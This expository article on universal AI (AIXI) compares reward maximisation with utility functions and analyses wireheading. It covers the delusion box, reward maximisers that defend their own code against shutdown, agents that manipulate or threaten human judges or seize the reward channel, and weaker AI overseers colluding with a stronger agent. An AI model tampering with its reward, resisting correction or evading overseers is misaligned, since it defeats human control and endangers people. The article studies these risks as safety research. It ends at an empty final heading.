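# Reward as an input versus utility over histories or world models in universal agents

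## What is reward in the history-based setting, and what could replace it?

Universal artificial intelligence is a mathematical theory of agents that learn to act in any environment a computer could simulate. Its central agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent receives a number, the reward, after each action and tries to make the sum of its rewards large. With unlimited computing power, AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives simple hypotheses more weight, and plans ahead to the end of its life. No computer can run AIXI. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, treat it as a theoretical upper limit on machine intelligence and acknowledge a significant gap between it and present practice.

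AIXI gets its goal from whoever or whatever sends its reward, not from a task description that the designer writes into the agent. An alternative design builds in a utility function, a fixed rule that scores outcomes, so the environment only has to send observations. The choice affects what a very capable agent has reason to do to its own inputs, which is largely why researchers have proposed replacements for reward since 2011. Their proposals share most of AIXI's formal setting.

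### The interaction loop

The agent and the environment take turns. At step $t$ the agent chooses an action $a_t$, and the environment answers with a percept $e_t$. In the standard setting the percept is a pair $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, an observation and a reward. The history before step $t$ is everything exchanged so far:

$$h_{<t} = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \ldots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}.$$

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) defines the agent and the environment as functions of this sequence. A policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ gives the probability of each action after each history. An environment $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$ gives the probability of each percept after each history and action. The sets of actions and percepts are finite, so the agent and the environment exchange only a finite amount of information in each step.

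When an agent plays chess, for example, its actions are moves and the state is the arrangement of the pieces on the board. The observation is an image that a camera above the board sends at every step. The reward is a number typed by a judge who watches the game. The judge types 1 when the agent has won, −1 when it has lost, and 0 at all other times. The agent never receives the state itself, only the image and the number, which both ordinarily depend on the state.

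The camera and the scoring follow Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012). The judge comes from Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which distinguishes the number the judge assigns from the number the agent receives. The judge assigns a state $s$ the number $\check r = u^*(s)$, where $u^*$ is the judge's own standard, and the agent receives $r = d_s(\check r)$. The function $d_s$ represents any change to the number on its way to the agent. Normally the number doesn't change, so $r = \check r$. A delusion box, which is any device that lets the agent rewrite its own percepts, would replace $d_s$ with a function the agent chooses.

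Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the interaction between agent and environment as two computing machines joined by two tapes. The agent writes actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access. Leike calls this the dualistic model. It describes a chess program accurately enough, but the separation fails for a robot, because its processor and sensors are part of the world it acts on.

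### Planning when the environment is known

Suppose for the moment that the agent knows the true environment, $\mu$, and will live for $m$ steps. The value of a history is the largest expected sum of rewards that the agent can still collect after it. Hutter computes it by recursion:

$$V(h_{<t}) = \max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \mu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)\,\bigl[\, r_t + V(h_{<t} a_t e_t) \,\bigr],$$

with $V = 0$ after step $m$. For each action, the agent goes through the percepts that could follow, adds the reward inside each percept to the value of the longer history, and averages the results by probability. It then takes the action with the highest average. If a risky last move wins with probability 0.7 and loses otherwise, its value is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. A move that secures a draw has value 0, so the agent takes the risk.

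The look-ahead matters because reward can be rare. The judge types 0 through most of a game, so an agent that maximised only the next reward would see no difference between most of its moves. The number of steps over which the agent adds up rewards is its horizon. When there is no fixed lifetime, discounting limits the look-ahead instead. The reward at step $k$ is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which keeps the infinite sum finite. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the next 459 steps carry 99 per cent of the total weight, so the agent has an effective horizon of a few hundred steps but no sharp cut-off.

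Most of reinforcement learning assumes a Markov decision process, in which the latest observation and action fix the probabilities of the next percept, regardless of what happened earlier. Practitioners therefore call the observation a state. The history-based setting does not make this assumption, and the chess agent's camera image does not satisfy it. A hand may cover part of the board, and even a perfect image of the pieces does not show whether a king has moved earlier and so lost the right to castle. The history-based theory instead treats the complete history as the state. As Hutter points out, each such state occurs at most once in the agent's life. The agent cannot learn by returning to the same state many times, as many standard algorithms do, and has to generalise through its hypotheses about the environment.

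### The AIXI rule

AIXI does not know $\mu$. It uses the same plan but replaces $\mu$ with a weighted mixture over all computable environments. Hutter's 2012 article puts the whole agent into one line, here with $t$ for the current step and $e$ for the pair of observation and reward:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \ldots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \bigl[\, r_t + \ldots + r_m \,\bigr] \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m) = e_1 \ldots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

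The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each program $q$ is a hypothesis about the environment. Given the actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$, it prints a sequence of percepts. The last sum includes only programs whose output matches the percept sequence under consideration. That sequence begins with the percepts the agent has actually received, so a program is permanently excluded once it gets one of them wrong, which is the only way AIXI learns.

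A program $q$ that is $\ell(q)$ bits long has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than another counts for about a thousandth as much. The weight is the probability that fair coin flips, fed to $U$ as input, would spell out exactly $q$. This weighting is a formal version of Occam's razor, because it keeps every hypothesis that fits the evidence and favours the simple ones. A mixture of deterministic programs can represent noisy environments, so they need no separate treatment.

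The bracket contains the rewards still to come. The alternating maxima and sums are the recursion from the known case, written out in full. Each maximum is a choice by the agent, and the sum that follows it averages over the environment's possible responses, up to step $m$.

Many later papers write the mixture over environments instead of programs,

$$\xi = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu, \qquad w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)},$$

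where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes $\nu$. An agent that plans with a mixture of this kind is a universal agent, and AIXI is the one that maximises reward.

If the true environment is computable, the predictions of $\xi$ converge to the true probabilities along the history that the agent actually produces. The theory is weaker on how well the agent then behaves. Hutter argued in 2003 that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but Leike later showed that an unlucky choice of $U$, which determines the weights, can make AIXI behave very badly. AIXI is still optimal relative to its weights, in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward when the environments are averaged using those weights. This guarantee covers only reward, so whether the chess agent plays good chess depends on how the judge's numbers relate to what happens on the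 board.

### Reward is something the agent predicts

In the AIXI rule, the reward $r_t$ is both the term that the agent adds up and part of the percept. Every program therefore has to print the reward along with the observation, and AIXI keeps only the programs that have printed both correctly. It thus learns what produces its reward in the same way as it learns what produces its camera images.

The rule does not refer to a judge, a board or a win. Two programs might both have reproduced every percept so far, one by computing the reward from the position of the pieces and the other by computing it from the key the judge presses, which has always matched the position. Their predictions agree until some action leads to a case where the key and the position differ. AIXI weights each program by its length and counts the reward that program predicts. It has no term that would make the position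 the real goal and the key press only a report of it.

Genewein and colleagues describe the reward as a signal that gives partial information about the task, and AIXI's hypotheses as pairs of environment dynamics and a reward function. This fairly describes how a designer would use the agent, but in the formula the reward function is part of the program $q$ rather than a separate term. The agent can test the reward function only against the reward values it receives.

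Hutter chose this arrangement for the sake of control. Without the reward, the agent and the environment are symmetrical, two machines that exchange symbols. Hutter used the reward to break the symmetry because people will eventually be part of the agent's environment and, in his words, "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". Almost anything can send the reward. Leike mentions a human supervisor or a module that checks whether the agent has reached a set goal. For a humanoid robot, Hutter suggested combining the battery level and the condition of the robot's parts with rewards and punishments from a teacher. This arrangement is convenient because a judge who can recognise a win can train the agent even if the judge can't define what a win is.

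### The general agent

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, separate the goal from the rest of the machinery. Their agent has a prior $\rho$ over environments, a utility function $u$ that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every finite history, and a horizon function $w$ that fixes how much the utility at each future step counts. The value of a history, seen from step $t$, is

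$$v_t(h) = w(t, |h|)\, u(h) + \max_{a} \sum_{e} \rho(e \mid h a)\, v_t(h a e),$$

where $|h|$ is the number of steps in $h$. The agent takes the action with the highest expected value. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) uses essentially the same definition.

The reward-maximising agent is the special case

$$u(h) = r_{|h|},$$

a utility function that reads off the latest reward and ignores everything else in the history. With AIXI's program-length weights for $\rho$, the result is AIXI. Rewards in this version lie between 0 and 1, so the chess judge would type 0 for a loss, ½ while the game is open or drawn, and 1 for a win.

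Changing $u$ does not change $\rho$, so two agents with the same prior but different utility functions make the same predictions after the same history and differ only in which predicted futures they prefer. If $u$ does not depend on the reward, the environment need not provide one. For example, the chess agent's utility function could give 1 whenever the latest camera image shows the opponent checkmated, and the judge would no longer be needed.

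Some authors score the whole history once instead of adding up a score for each step. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, define utility on infinite histories, with the discounted reward sum as one example. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to use utilities on histories and make the reward an optional part of the percept. They also have to score histories that end, because some of AIXI's hypotheses stop predicting after finitely many steps.

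### Six places to put the goal

The alternatives differ in what the utility function takes as its input:

- A reward agent scores the reward in its latest percept, so the chess agent works for high numbers from the judge's keyboard.
- An observation-based utility function scores what the agent observes, such as a camera image of a checkmate.
- A utility function over the whole history can take the agent's own actions into account as well, and could give credit for a checkmate only if the agent had sent the moves that led to it.
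- A model-based utility function scores the state that the agent infers with its learned model of the world, in this case the position of the pieces.
- A value learner is uncertain which utility function is right and uses its percepts, the judge's numbers among them, as evidence about which positions are good.
- A knowledge-seeking agent scores the information it gains about its environment, and a won game is worth no more to it than an equally informative loss.

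These designs differ in how much the designer must specify. In their 2016 paper, Everitt and Hutter note that a reward agent requires no specification of the goal, while an agent that scores states requires a function from states to numbers. The rules of chess provide such a function, but nobody has one for a goal such as making people happy. The function would also have to work on the agent's internal representation of the world, which its designers may be unable to read.

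The same paper reduces the contrast between reward and utility to a single step. Let $P(s \mid a)$ be the agent's probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $\bar r(s)$ the reward it expects to receive in that state. The two agents then rank actions by

$$V_{\text{reward}}(a) = \sum_{s} \bar r(s)\, P(s \mid a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad V_{\text{utility}}(a) = \sum_{s} u(s)\, P(s \mid a).$$

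If the agent is certain that the number it receives will always equal $u(s)$, the two formulas give every action the same value, and both agents choose the same chess moves. The values can differ only for actions that might lead to a state where the expected number differs from $u(s)$.

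## Why would a reward-maximising agent take over its own inputs?

Ring and Orseau asked in 2011 what an agent would do if it could always change the number it receives. They argue that any real-world agent has much control over its immediate surroundings, including the equipment that delivers its inputs, and that an intelligent one will probably find a way to use that control to raise its utility. Researchers often call this behaviour wireheading. *Model-based Utility Functions* traces the name to a 1954 experiment in which rats neglected to eat because they could activate a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains.

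### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into two parts. The inner environment contains everything the designer cares about, such as the chessboard, the camera and the judge. The delusion box stands between the inner environment and the agent. It takes each observation $o^e_t$ that the inner environment sends and turns it into the observation $o_t$ that the agent receives. In this notation the reward is part of the observation. The agent's action has two parts as well:

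$$a_t = \langle d_t,\, a^e_t \rangle, \qquad o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

The part $a^e_t$ is the ordinary action, such as a chess move, and $d_t$ is a program that the box runs at step $t$. The box starts with the identity function, which changes nothing. The inner environment cannot access the program, so the judge cannot block it.

Nobody tells the agent that its actions have two parts. It has to learn from experience what the $d_t$ part does, just as it learns what a chess move does.

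The chess agent needs only a very short program that replaces the judge's number with 1 and leaves the camera image unchanged, so the agent still sees the board. Everitt and Hutter's later function $d_s$ is a narrower version of the box that changes only the reward, which is all a reward maximiser needs to change. Agents that want to see a particular observation, or to predict their observations correctly, would have to overwrite the observations.

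### When the box is worth using

Let $P$ be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step it expects if the box exists and the agent leaves it alone. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and all values below are averages per step.

An agent that uses the box receives 1 at every step if the box exists and at least 0 if it does not. Using the box is therefore worth at least $P$.

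If the agent does not use the box, it receives $\bar r$ on average when the box exists and at most 1 otherwise. Leaving the box alone is therefore worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$.

The agent will certainly use the box once the first value exceeds the second:

$$P > P\bar r + (1 - P) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

An agent that averages a reward of 0.5 without the box uses it if $P$ is above 2/3. For an agent that averages 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91 because it has less to gain. The threshold is below 1 whenever $\bar r$ is below 1, so only an agent that already receives the maximum reward at every step has no reason to use the box.

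Skill at the task may raise $\bar r$ only slightly. On the scale from 0 to 1, the chess judge types ½ while a game is open and 1 when the agent wins. An agent that wins every game in 40 moves averages about 0.51, whereas the box would give it 1 throughout the game. Its threshold is about 0.67, almost the same as for an agent that always draws.

The formula gives the highest possible threshold for switching, because it compares the worst case for the box with the best case for honest play. If the agent instead expects $\bar r$ from honest play whether or not a box exists, the threshold falls to $P > \bar r$, which is 0.5 for the first agent instead of 0.67. It can fall further, because the agent can send a good chess move and a program for the box in the same action. If a world without a box ignores the program, the agent still earns $\bar r$ there. Using the box is then worth $P + (1-P)\bar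 r$, which is more than $\bar r$ for every $P$ above zero, so a slight suspicion that the box exists would be enough for the agent to try using it.

### What the argument assumes

Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" with "arguments" and reserve the words "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous work. *Model-based Utility Functions* also describes the arguments as less than complete proofs, although Ring and Orseau write them formally. The inequality is simple algebra. The weak point is $P$, because a footnote assumes that the agent has already explored its environment and that $P$ is high enough for the argument to hold.

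The argument also assumes that using the box does not reduce the agent's reward. If each step in the box carried a penalty $c$, the agent would receive only $1 - c$ per step there, and even an agent certain that the box exists would prefer honest play once $c$ exceeded $1 - \bar r$. A penalty just above 0.1 would deter the agent that averages 0.9, but deterring the agent that averages 0.5 would take a penalty above 0.5.

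The argument applies to any prior under which the agent comes to believe that the box exists, not just to AIXI's preference for short programs. Better reasoning would not stop the agent from using the box, because using it is not a mistake by the standard of the agent's own utility function. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful, would not prevent this either.

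### When the agent can lose its code

An agent that cannot be harmed has nothing to lose by using the box. Ring and Orseau therefore make the agent mortal. They place its program inside the inner environment, where both the agent and the environment can rewrite it, and an infinitely fast machine outside runs whatever program is there. Each action now has a third part, the agent's proposal for its next program. The environment returns the program that will actually run.

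For comparison, they define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step if its program is still identical to the original and 0 otherwise.

They then describe a special case in which the optimal reward maximiser behaves exactly like the survival agent. The environment contains a delusion box, and the reward maximiser knows how the whole environment works. The only programs that can ever run are the original reward maximiser and a "simpleton" that always sends the same action and makes the box output a reward of 0. The box can change the reward without hiding any information, because the rest of the observation can carry everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward.

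The equivalence takes two steps:

1. While the original program is running, it sets the box to output 1, because anything less would not be optimal. An intact program therefore means a reward of 1.
2. Once the simpleton has replaced it, the reward is 0. A reward of 1 therefore means an intact program.

The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the program is intact, which matches the survival agent's utility function. The reward maximiser and the survival agent look equally far ahead and know the same environment, so the same behaviour is optimal for both. Ring and Orseau think it is reasonable to expect a reward maximiser that must learn its environment to behave similarly, and identically in the limit, but they do not prove this.

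Ring and Orseau discuss the comparison with a drug addict and point out that, unlike a human drug user, the reward maximiser keeps its ability to reason and its information about the world. Once its reward is fixed at 1, its total reward depends only on the program's survival and no longer on the moves on the board, so all of its planning serves survival. If it looks a million steps ahead, deletion at the next step would lose it about a million units of reward, and an action that cut the risk of deletion by one in a thousand would raise its expected reward by about a thousand units. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating with the environment as ways a goal-seeking agent might find a safe place to use the box, and the same options would suit a reward maximiser.

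How strongly the agent protects itself, however, depends on the reward scale. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define death as when the environment stops sending percepts. AIXI's planning formula adds nothing for percepts that never arrive, so death counts as a reward of 0 for ever. They prove that an agent which knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative, and seeks it if rewards are always negative. Subtracting 1 from every reward can therefore reverse the agent's behaviour, though such a shift normally makes no difference in reinforcement learning. On a scale from −1 to 0, the highest reward a delusion box could give is 0. Death is worth the same, so the agent in the box would have no reason to protect its code. Ring and Orseau's result requires that the agent receive less reward after losing its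 code than it would from the box, which their scale from 0 to 1 ensures.

Martin and colleagues also show that as long as AIXI stays alive, its estimate of the risk of dying on its present course falls towards zero, whatever the true risk is. It may still assign a high risk to actions it never takes. A learning agent could therefore underestimate real dangers on its usual course and avoid harmless alternatives. As a result, it might protect its program much less effectively than the informed agent in the special case.

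### A restatement with a known tampering action

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a related result in a different setting, the partially observable Markov decision process, where the world has a finite number of hidden states. The agent cannot see the current state, so it keeps a belief (a probability for each state) and chooses actions to maximise its discounted sum of rewards.

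Nayebi adds an action named REWIRE. The first time the agent takes it, it permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant $R^{+}$ that is more than twice the highest reward available by honest means, $R_{\max}$. With discount factor $\gamma$, the proof compares two sums:

$$\text{REWIRE: } \frac{R^{+}}{1-\gamma} \qquad\qquad \text{never REWIRE: at most } \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

If $\gamma = 0.99$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $R^{+} = 2.1$, rewiring is worth 210 and honest behaviour at most 100. Rewiring is worth more under every belief the agent might hold, so the optimal agent rewires whenever it can. Nayebi notes that the argument also applies to history-based environments, because it depends only on the rewards that follow the action.

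Nayebi proves this, whereas Ring and Orseau argued for it, but the proof assumes much of what they had to argue for. The agent knows that REWIRE exists and what it does, so the probability $P$ plays no role. The action always works, carries no penalty and lasts forever. The proof also requires the tampered reward to be far above any honest one. Rewards from Ring and Orseau's box have the same limit of 1 as honest rewards, and the agent gains from using the box only because honest rewards usually fall short of that limit. Nayebi's assumption does not hold if a judge already types the highest number the channel can carry. The factor of two is there for another part of the proposition, about catastrophic states. The comparison above only requires $R^{+}$ to exceed $R_{\max}$.

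Nayebi uses the result to argue against relying on a single reward signal to make an agent corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction and shutdown. Nayebi instead proposes keeping five utility functions separate and giving the safety-related ones priority over the task.

### Would the agent ever find the box?

AIXI may never learn of the box, or may never try it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take, and that it explores too little to correct a bad prior. They prove that for any computable policy, such as playing chess and leaving the box alone, some choice of weights makes AIXI follow it, as long as the policy's expected reward does not fall too close to zero.

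Their construction gives nearly all of the total weight to one hypothesis, under which the world behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but the reward is 0 forever after the first departure from it. AIXI never departs, so it never sees evidence against the hypothesis. Therefore, not every version of AIXI must end up in the delusion box. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* cites Ring and Orseau for AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking", but omits their assumption about exploration.

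A prior of this kind would be a poor safeguard, though. It deters the agent from every departure from the policy it favours, including better chess moves, so a designer would already have to know a good policy to build the prior around. *AIXIjs* (2017), a browser demonstration of small universal agents, includes an experiment in which the agent started in a corner of a maze, with a prior that made the neighbouring squares very likely to be traps. The agent would lose 5 points per step for ever in a trap, and 1 per step by waiting. There were no traps, but the agent stayed in the corner for the whole run and never earned a positive reward.

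An agent does not have to tamper with its inputs to learn what tampering does. AIXI plans with programs that predict the results of actions it has never taken. If its experience supports a program in which the reward comes from a particular wire, that program also predicts what would happen if the agent interfered with the wire. A second experiment in *AIXIjs* illustrates the planning step. The maze contained a dispenser that paid 100 points three times out of four, and a tile that let the agent modify its sensors so that every later reward would read about $10^{16}$. At first the agent searched for the dispenser. When the tile came within six steps, the limit of its look-ahead, it abandoned the search and went straight to the tile. Its model must already have predicted the tile's effect, so the experiment shows what an agent does with such knowledge but not how it would acquire it. Afterwards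 every action was equally good and the agent did nothing useful. Nothing in the maze could damage the agent's program, so it did not need to plan for its survival.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that humans can see how an agent could gain reward by tampering with its reward function, and that there is no principled reason why an advanced learning system could not see it too. This argument concerns whether a system could find such a method, not how soon it would or whether training would stop it from trying.

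Many trained systems learn by trial and error instead of planning with an explicit model. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave such agents an opportunity to tamper. The agents had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They were also rewarded for relieving three artificial needs, and one of their seven actions reset all three needs at once. Without the tampering action, 71 of 80 training runs learned the task, but with it only 2 of 80 did. The agents could easily discover the action because they could try it at any moment.

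However, these agents were not carrying out Ring and Orseau's calculation. The reward from relieving needs could never exceed 0.75 in an episode, and solving the task gave more than that, so the best plan was to tamper once or twice and still reach the goal. But the trained agents kept choosing among their actions almost at random, and a tampering action with little or no penalty prevented them from learning the task even though their reward favoured it. A penalty of 0.01 per use hardly helped, with 3 of 20 runs succeeding, but with a penalty of 0.1 every run succeeded. A small penalty could work because the total reward available from tampering was low. Ring and Orseau's box gives the maximum reward at every step, so a penalty would have to outweigh the difference between that maximum and honest reward for as long as the agent used the box.

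## What happens when people supply the reward?

An agent that gets its reward from a person can obtain it dishonestly in more ways than Ring and Orseau's delusion box allows. Arbital's *Environmental goals* considers an agent that earns reward when a human observer sees an apricot on a plate. The agent could fool the observer with a fake apricot, take over the reward button, change how a button press affects its percept, or take over the sensory channel that carries the reward. The delusion box represents the last two, while the first two target the person and the button and could be attempted with ordinary actions such as speech. The chess agent might persuade the judge that it had won a lost game, or get hold of the judge's keyboard.

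### Manipulating or replacing the judge

In 2003, Hutter wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents might raise their rewards by "psychologically manipulating their human 'teachers', or by threatening them". He regarded this as a general consequence of successful AI, not just of AIXI, because any intelligence superior to humans can manipulate them. The passage also appears in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005).

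Hutter expected AIXI to show more restraint when there are no people to manipulate, for example when the reward serves a robot's survival. AIXI might then hack directly into its reward feedback, but he thought it probably wouldn't, because hacking is unlikely to help it survive in the long term. He compared this to how most people avoid hard drugs.

AIXI has a reason not to hack its reward if the hack would shorten its life. A robot that falsifies its battery reading and then fails to recharge will soon stop and receive no more reward. But AIXI values survival only as a means to reward, so it has no reason to refrain if it can falsify the reading and still recharge on time. Ring and Orseau's mortal agent does the equivalent by setting its reward to 1 while also protecting its program.

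A person who controls the reward might hope to bargain with the agent. *Reward button alignment* describes a brain-like AI whose reward function is connected to a button on a wall. The AI would generally come to want the person to press the button, much as an animal wants more of an addictive drug after a few doses. The person could then offer to press it in return for work.

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) gives a reason to doubt that such a bargain would last. A reward maximiser's goal is reward, not what people meant the reward to encourage, so it has reason to replace them once it can get more reward without them. Even if the chess agent wins every game, an honest judge gives it only about half a point per step, so a device that kept pressing the 1 key would give it nearly twice as much.

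### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that manipulation would remain a problem even if people's judgement were perfect. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* summarises their example. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number the camera records as its reward.

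Let $b_t$ be the number on the box and $c_t$ the number the camera sees. The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways:

$$\mu_{\text{dist}}:\; r_t = b_t \qquad\qquad \mu_{\text{prox}}:\; r_t = c_t.$$

Michael Cohen calls the first model distal, because it places the source of reward far from the agent, and the second proximal. In chess, reward depends on the position on the board under the distal model and on the key the judge presses under the proximal model. Other models fall in between, such as one in which the reward is the number sent down the wire from the camera.

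If the two models agree about everything except the source of reward, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\mu_{\text{prox}} \mid h)}{P(\mu_{\text{dist}} \mid h)} = \frac{w_{\text{prox}}}{w_{\text{dist}}} \times \frac{\mu_{\text{prox}}(h)}{\mu_{\text{dist}}(h)}.$$

As long as the camera has an unobstructed view of the box, $b_t = c_t$ at every step, so both models assign the history the same probability and the last factor is 1. However long the agent works honestly, it stays as uncertain between the two models as it was at the start.

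The agent can test which model is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It will receive the number on the paper, which the distal model did not predict. The test could not have supported the distal model, because the agent receives only what the camera passes on. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent can never separate the message from what it refers to. The agent may decide that people were satisfied by sending the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

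In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a host suggested that designers could correct the agent during training by covering the camera a few times and telling the agent that those rewards did not count. Cohen replied that the correction also has to reach the agent through some signal, such as a button. The proximal model then needs only an extra clause, that the reward is what the camera sees unless someone is pressing the button. The clause makes the model longer and therefore somewhat less plausible. Cohen thought that enough such corrections might lead an agent to dismiss the proximal model from the outset, and he hoped that others would investigate.

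### When the test is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows when a rational agent would run the test. Suppose that honest work earns 0.6 per step under either model, and that controlling the camera earns 1 per step if the proximal model is right. The agent gives the proximal model a small probability $p$, so without a test it would keep working honestly. The test costs $c$ units of reward and gains 0.4 per step if the proximal model turns out to be right. Over $m$ remaining steps it is worth running if

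$$0.4\,p\,m > c.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $c = 1$, the agent needs a little over 25 remaining steps to justify the test. If it thinks the distal model is a billion times more likely, it needs about 2.5 billion steps. An agent that plans far ahead will therefore investigate a possibility that a short-sighted one ignores.

### The six assumptions

On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen set out six assumptions behind the argument. The first four imply that the agent will run the test, and the last two imply that it can act on the result.

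1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a human would. Cohen's example is an agent that plays each of a series of unfamiliar video games 50 times. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds finding out what earns reward in that game. The assumption is weakest for narrow tasks, which a system may perform well without any such reasoning.

2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and takes the value of information into account. Cohen has designed an agent that violates this assumption, so an advanced agent need not satisfy it. However, Cohen expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do.

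3. The agent does not start out with an overwhelming preference for the distal model. This depends heavily on the agent's surroundings. Cohen thinks the assumption fails for an agent that only plays simulated chess, because "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a model of the Earth, a computer and a program that simulates the game. An agent that works in the real world has to model computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

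4. The test costs little. A short planning horizon undermines this assumption, because the test takes up a larger share of the time the agent cares about. So does a narrow choice of actions, since a chess program could hardly run the experiment by moving pawns. An agent that no longer receives rewards cannot run it at all.

5. Some available course of action would give the agent lasting control of its reward. Cohen considers this probable when the agent has a rich enough choice of actions. The designers may be able to make it false by confining the agent.

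6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent in a game it is possible to win. The opponents here are the people who would try to stop it. This is close to true by definition, but it does not say how capable an agent has to be before it qualifies as sufficiently advanced.

AIXI satisfies the first two assumptions almost by construction, because it considers every computable hypothesis and its planning formula includes the benefit of making later choices with better information. The third depends on program length. If the shortest distal program is 30 bits shorter than the shortest proximal one, AIXI gives it about a billion times the weight, but a different universal machine could reverse an advantage of that size. The fourth can fail too. Under Leike and Hutter's prior, AIXI expects any departure from its usual policy to be ruinous, even holding up a piece of paper.

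### Why the agent would keep defending the signal

Once the agent learns that its reward depends on what the camera records, it tries to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible. Covering the display would raise the reward immediately, but people would notice and switch the agent off. Cohen therefore thinks that tampering makes sense for a far-sighted agent only if it can prevent people from intervening. One host asked whether the agent could change its own code, which sounds easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that setting a memory cell to the maximum gains the agent little if someone shuts the computer down the next day.

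The agent would also have no natural point at which to stop. Like Ring and Orseau's mortal agent, it gains a lot from a small cut in risk when it looks far ahead. With a billion steps of reward at stake, raising the probability that its control is secure from $1 - 10^{-6}$ to $1 - 10^{-7}$ gains

$$(10^{-6} - 10^{-7}) \times 10^{9} = 900$$

units of expected reward. The energy this takes does not appear anywhere in the sum, so the agent does not count it as a cost. Discounting makes the gain much smaller but not zero. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the whole future is worth at most 100 units and the same improvement gains 0.00009.

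The agent would want all the usable energy on Earth to secure a fortress around its camera, leaving none for people. The Conversation lists asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the threats that more energy could reduce. Without energy, people could no longer do things such as grow food, according to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*.

The calculation shows that the agent has an incentive to expand, but not how far it would go. Expansion carries risks, and an agent with nearly perfect security has a lot to lose from a plan that might fail. Cohen uses similar reasoning to explain why an agent already sure of its reward would hesitate to take its own computer apart. The agent would expand only by methods that reduced its total risk, and whether such methods would extend to taking all the Earth's energy depends on the argument's factual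 assumptions.

Other AI systems might not provide much protection. Cohen considers a case where people use several moderately superhuman agents to restrain a more capable one. The stronger agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and the weaker ones would have no reason to refuse. Cohen expects two equally powerful agents to cooperate too, since a defence against comets, for example, would protect both reward signals. Designers could reward one agent for preventing the other's success, but Cohen considers this unstable because a small advantage could decide the contest. These arguments are informal, and the first depends on the weaker agents trusting the offer.

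### Does the agent have to care about reward?

A popular objection on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, is that training a system with reward does not make it want reward. A host of the podcast Hear This Idea attributed this view to Alex Turner, among others, and illustrated it with dog breeding. A breeder who keeps the best performer from every litter may end up with very capable dogs, but the dogs never learn that they are being selected and do not work for a treat.

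Cohen replied that the word "reward" can be dropped. A system that faces new tasks has to use some observation, such as the score in a video game, as evidence of what it should achieve, and it may be able to interfere with that observation. Cohen accepts that a system could be convinced that only winning at chess matters, but calls this a very strong bias towards the distal model. On this account, the objection challenges the third assumption.

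The host also pointed out that evolution selected people for having descendants, yet few people make that their explicit aim. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and selects only on lives people have actually lived. Sperm banks, for example, have not existed long enough for evolution to adapt human behaviour to them. A training algorithm with a model of the world could test a system's behaviour in new situations like this before they arise.

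The replies make a good case that an agent which has to discover its goals as it works could be led to control the evidence about them. They are less persuasive about a system that learns a fixed goal in training and then pursues it competently. The objection does not apply to AIXI, which is defined as maximising the reward it receives. Whether trained networks do anything similar has to be tested by experiment.

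### Confining the agent together with its judge

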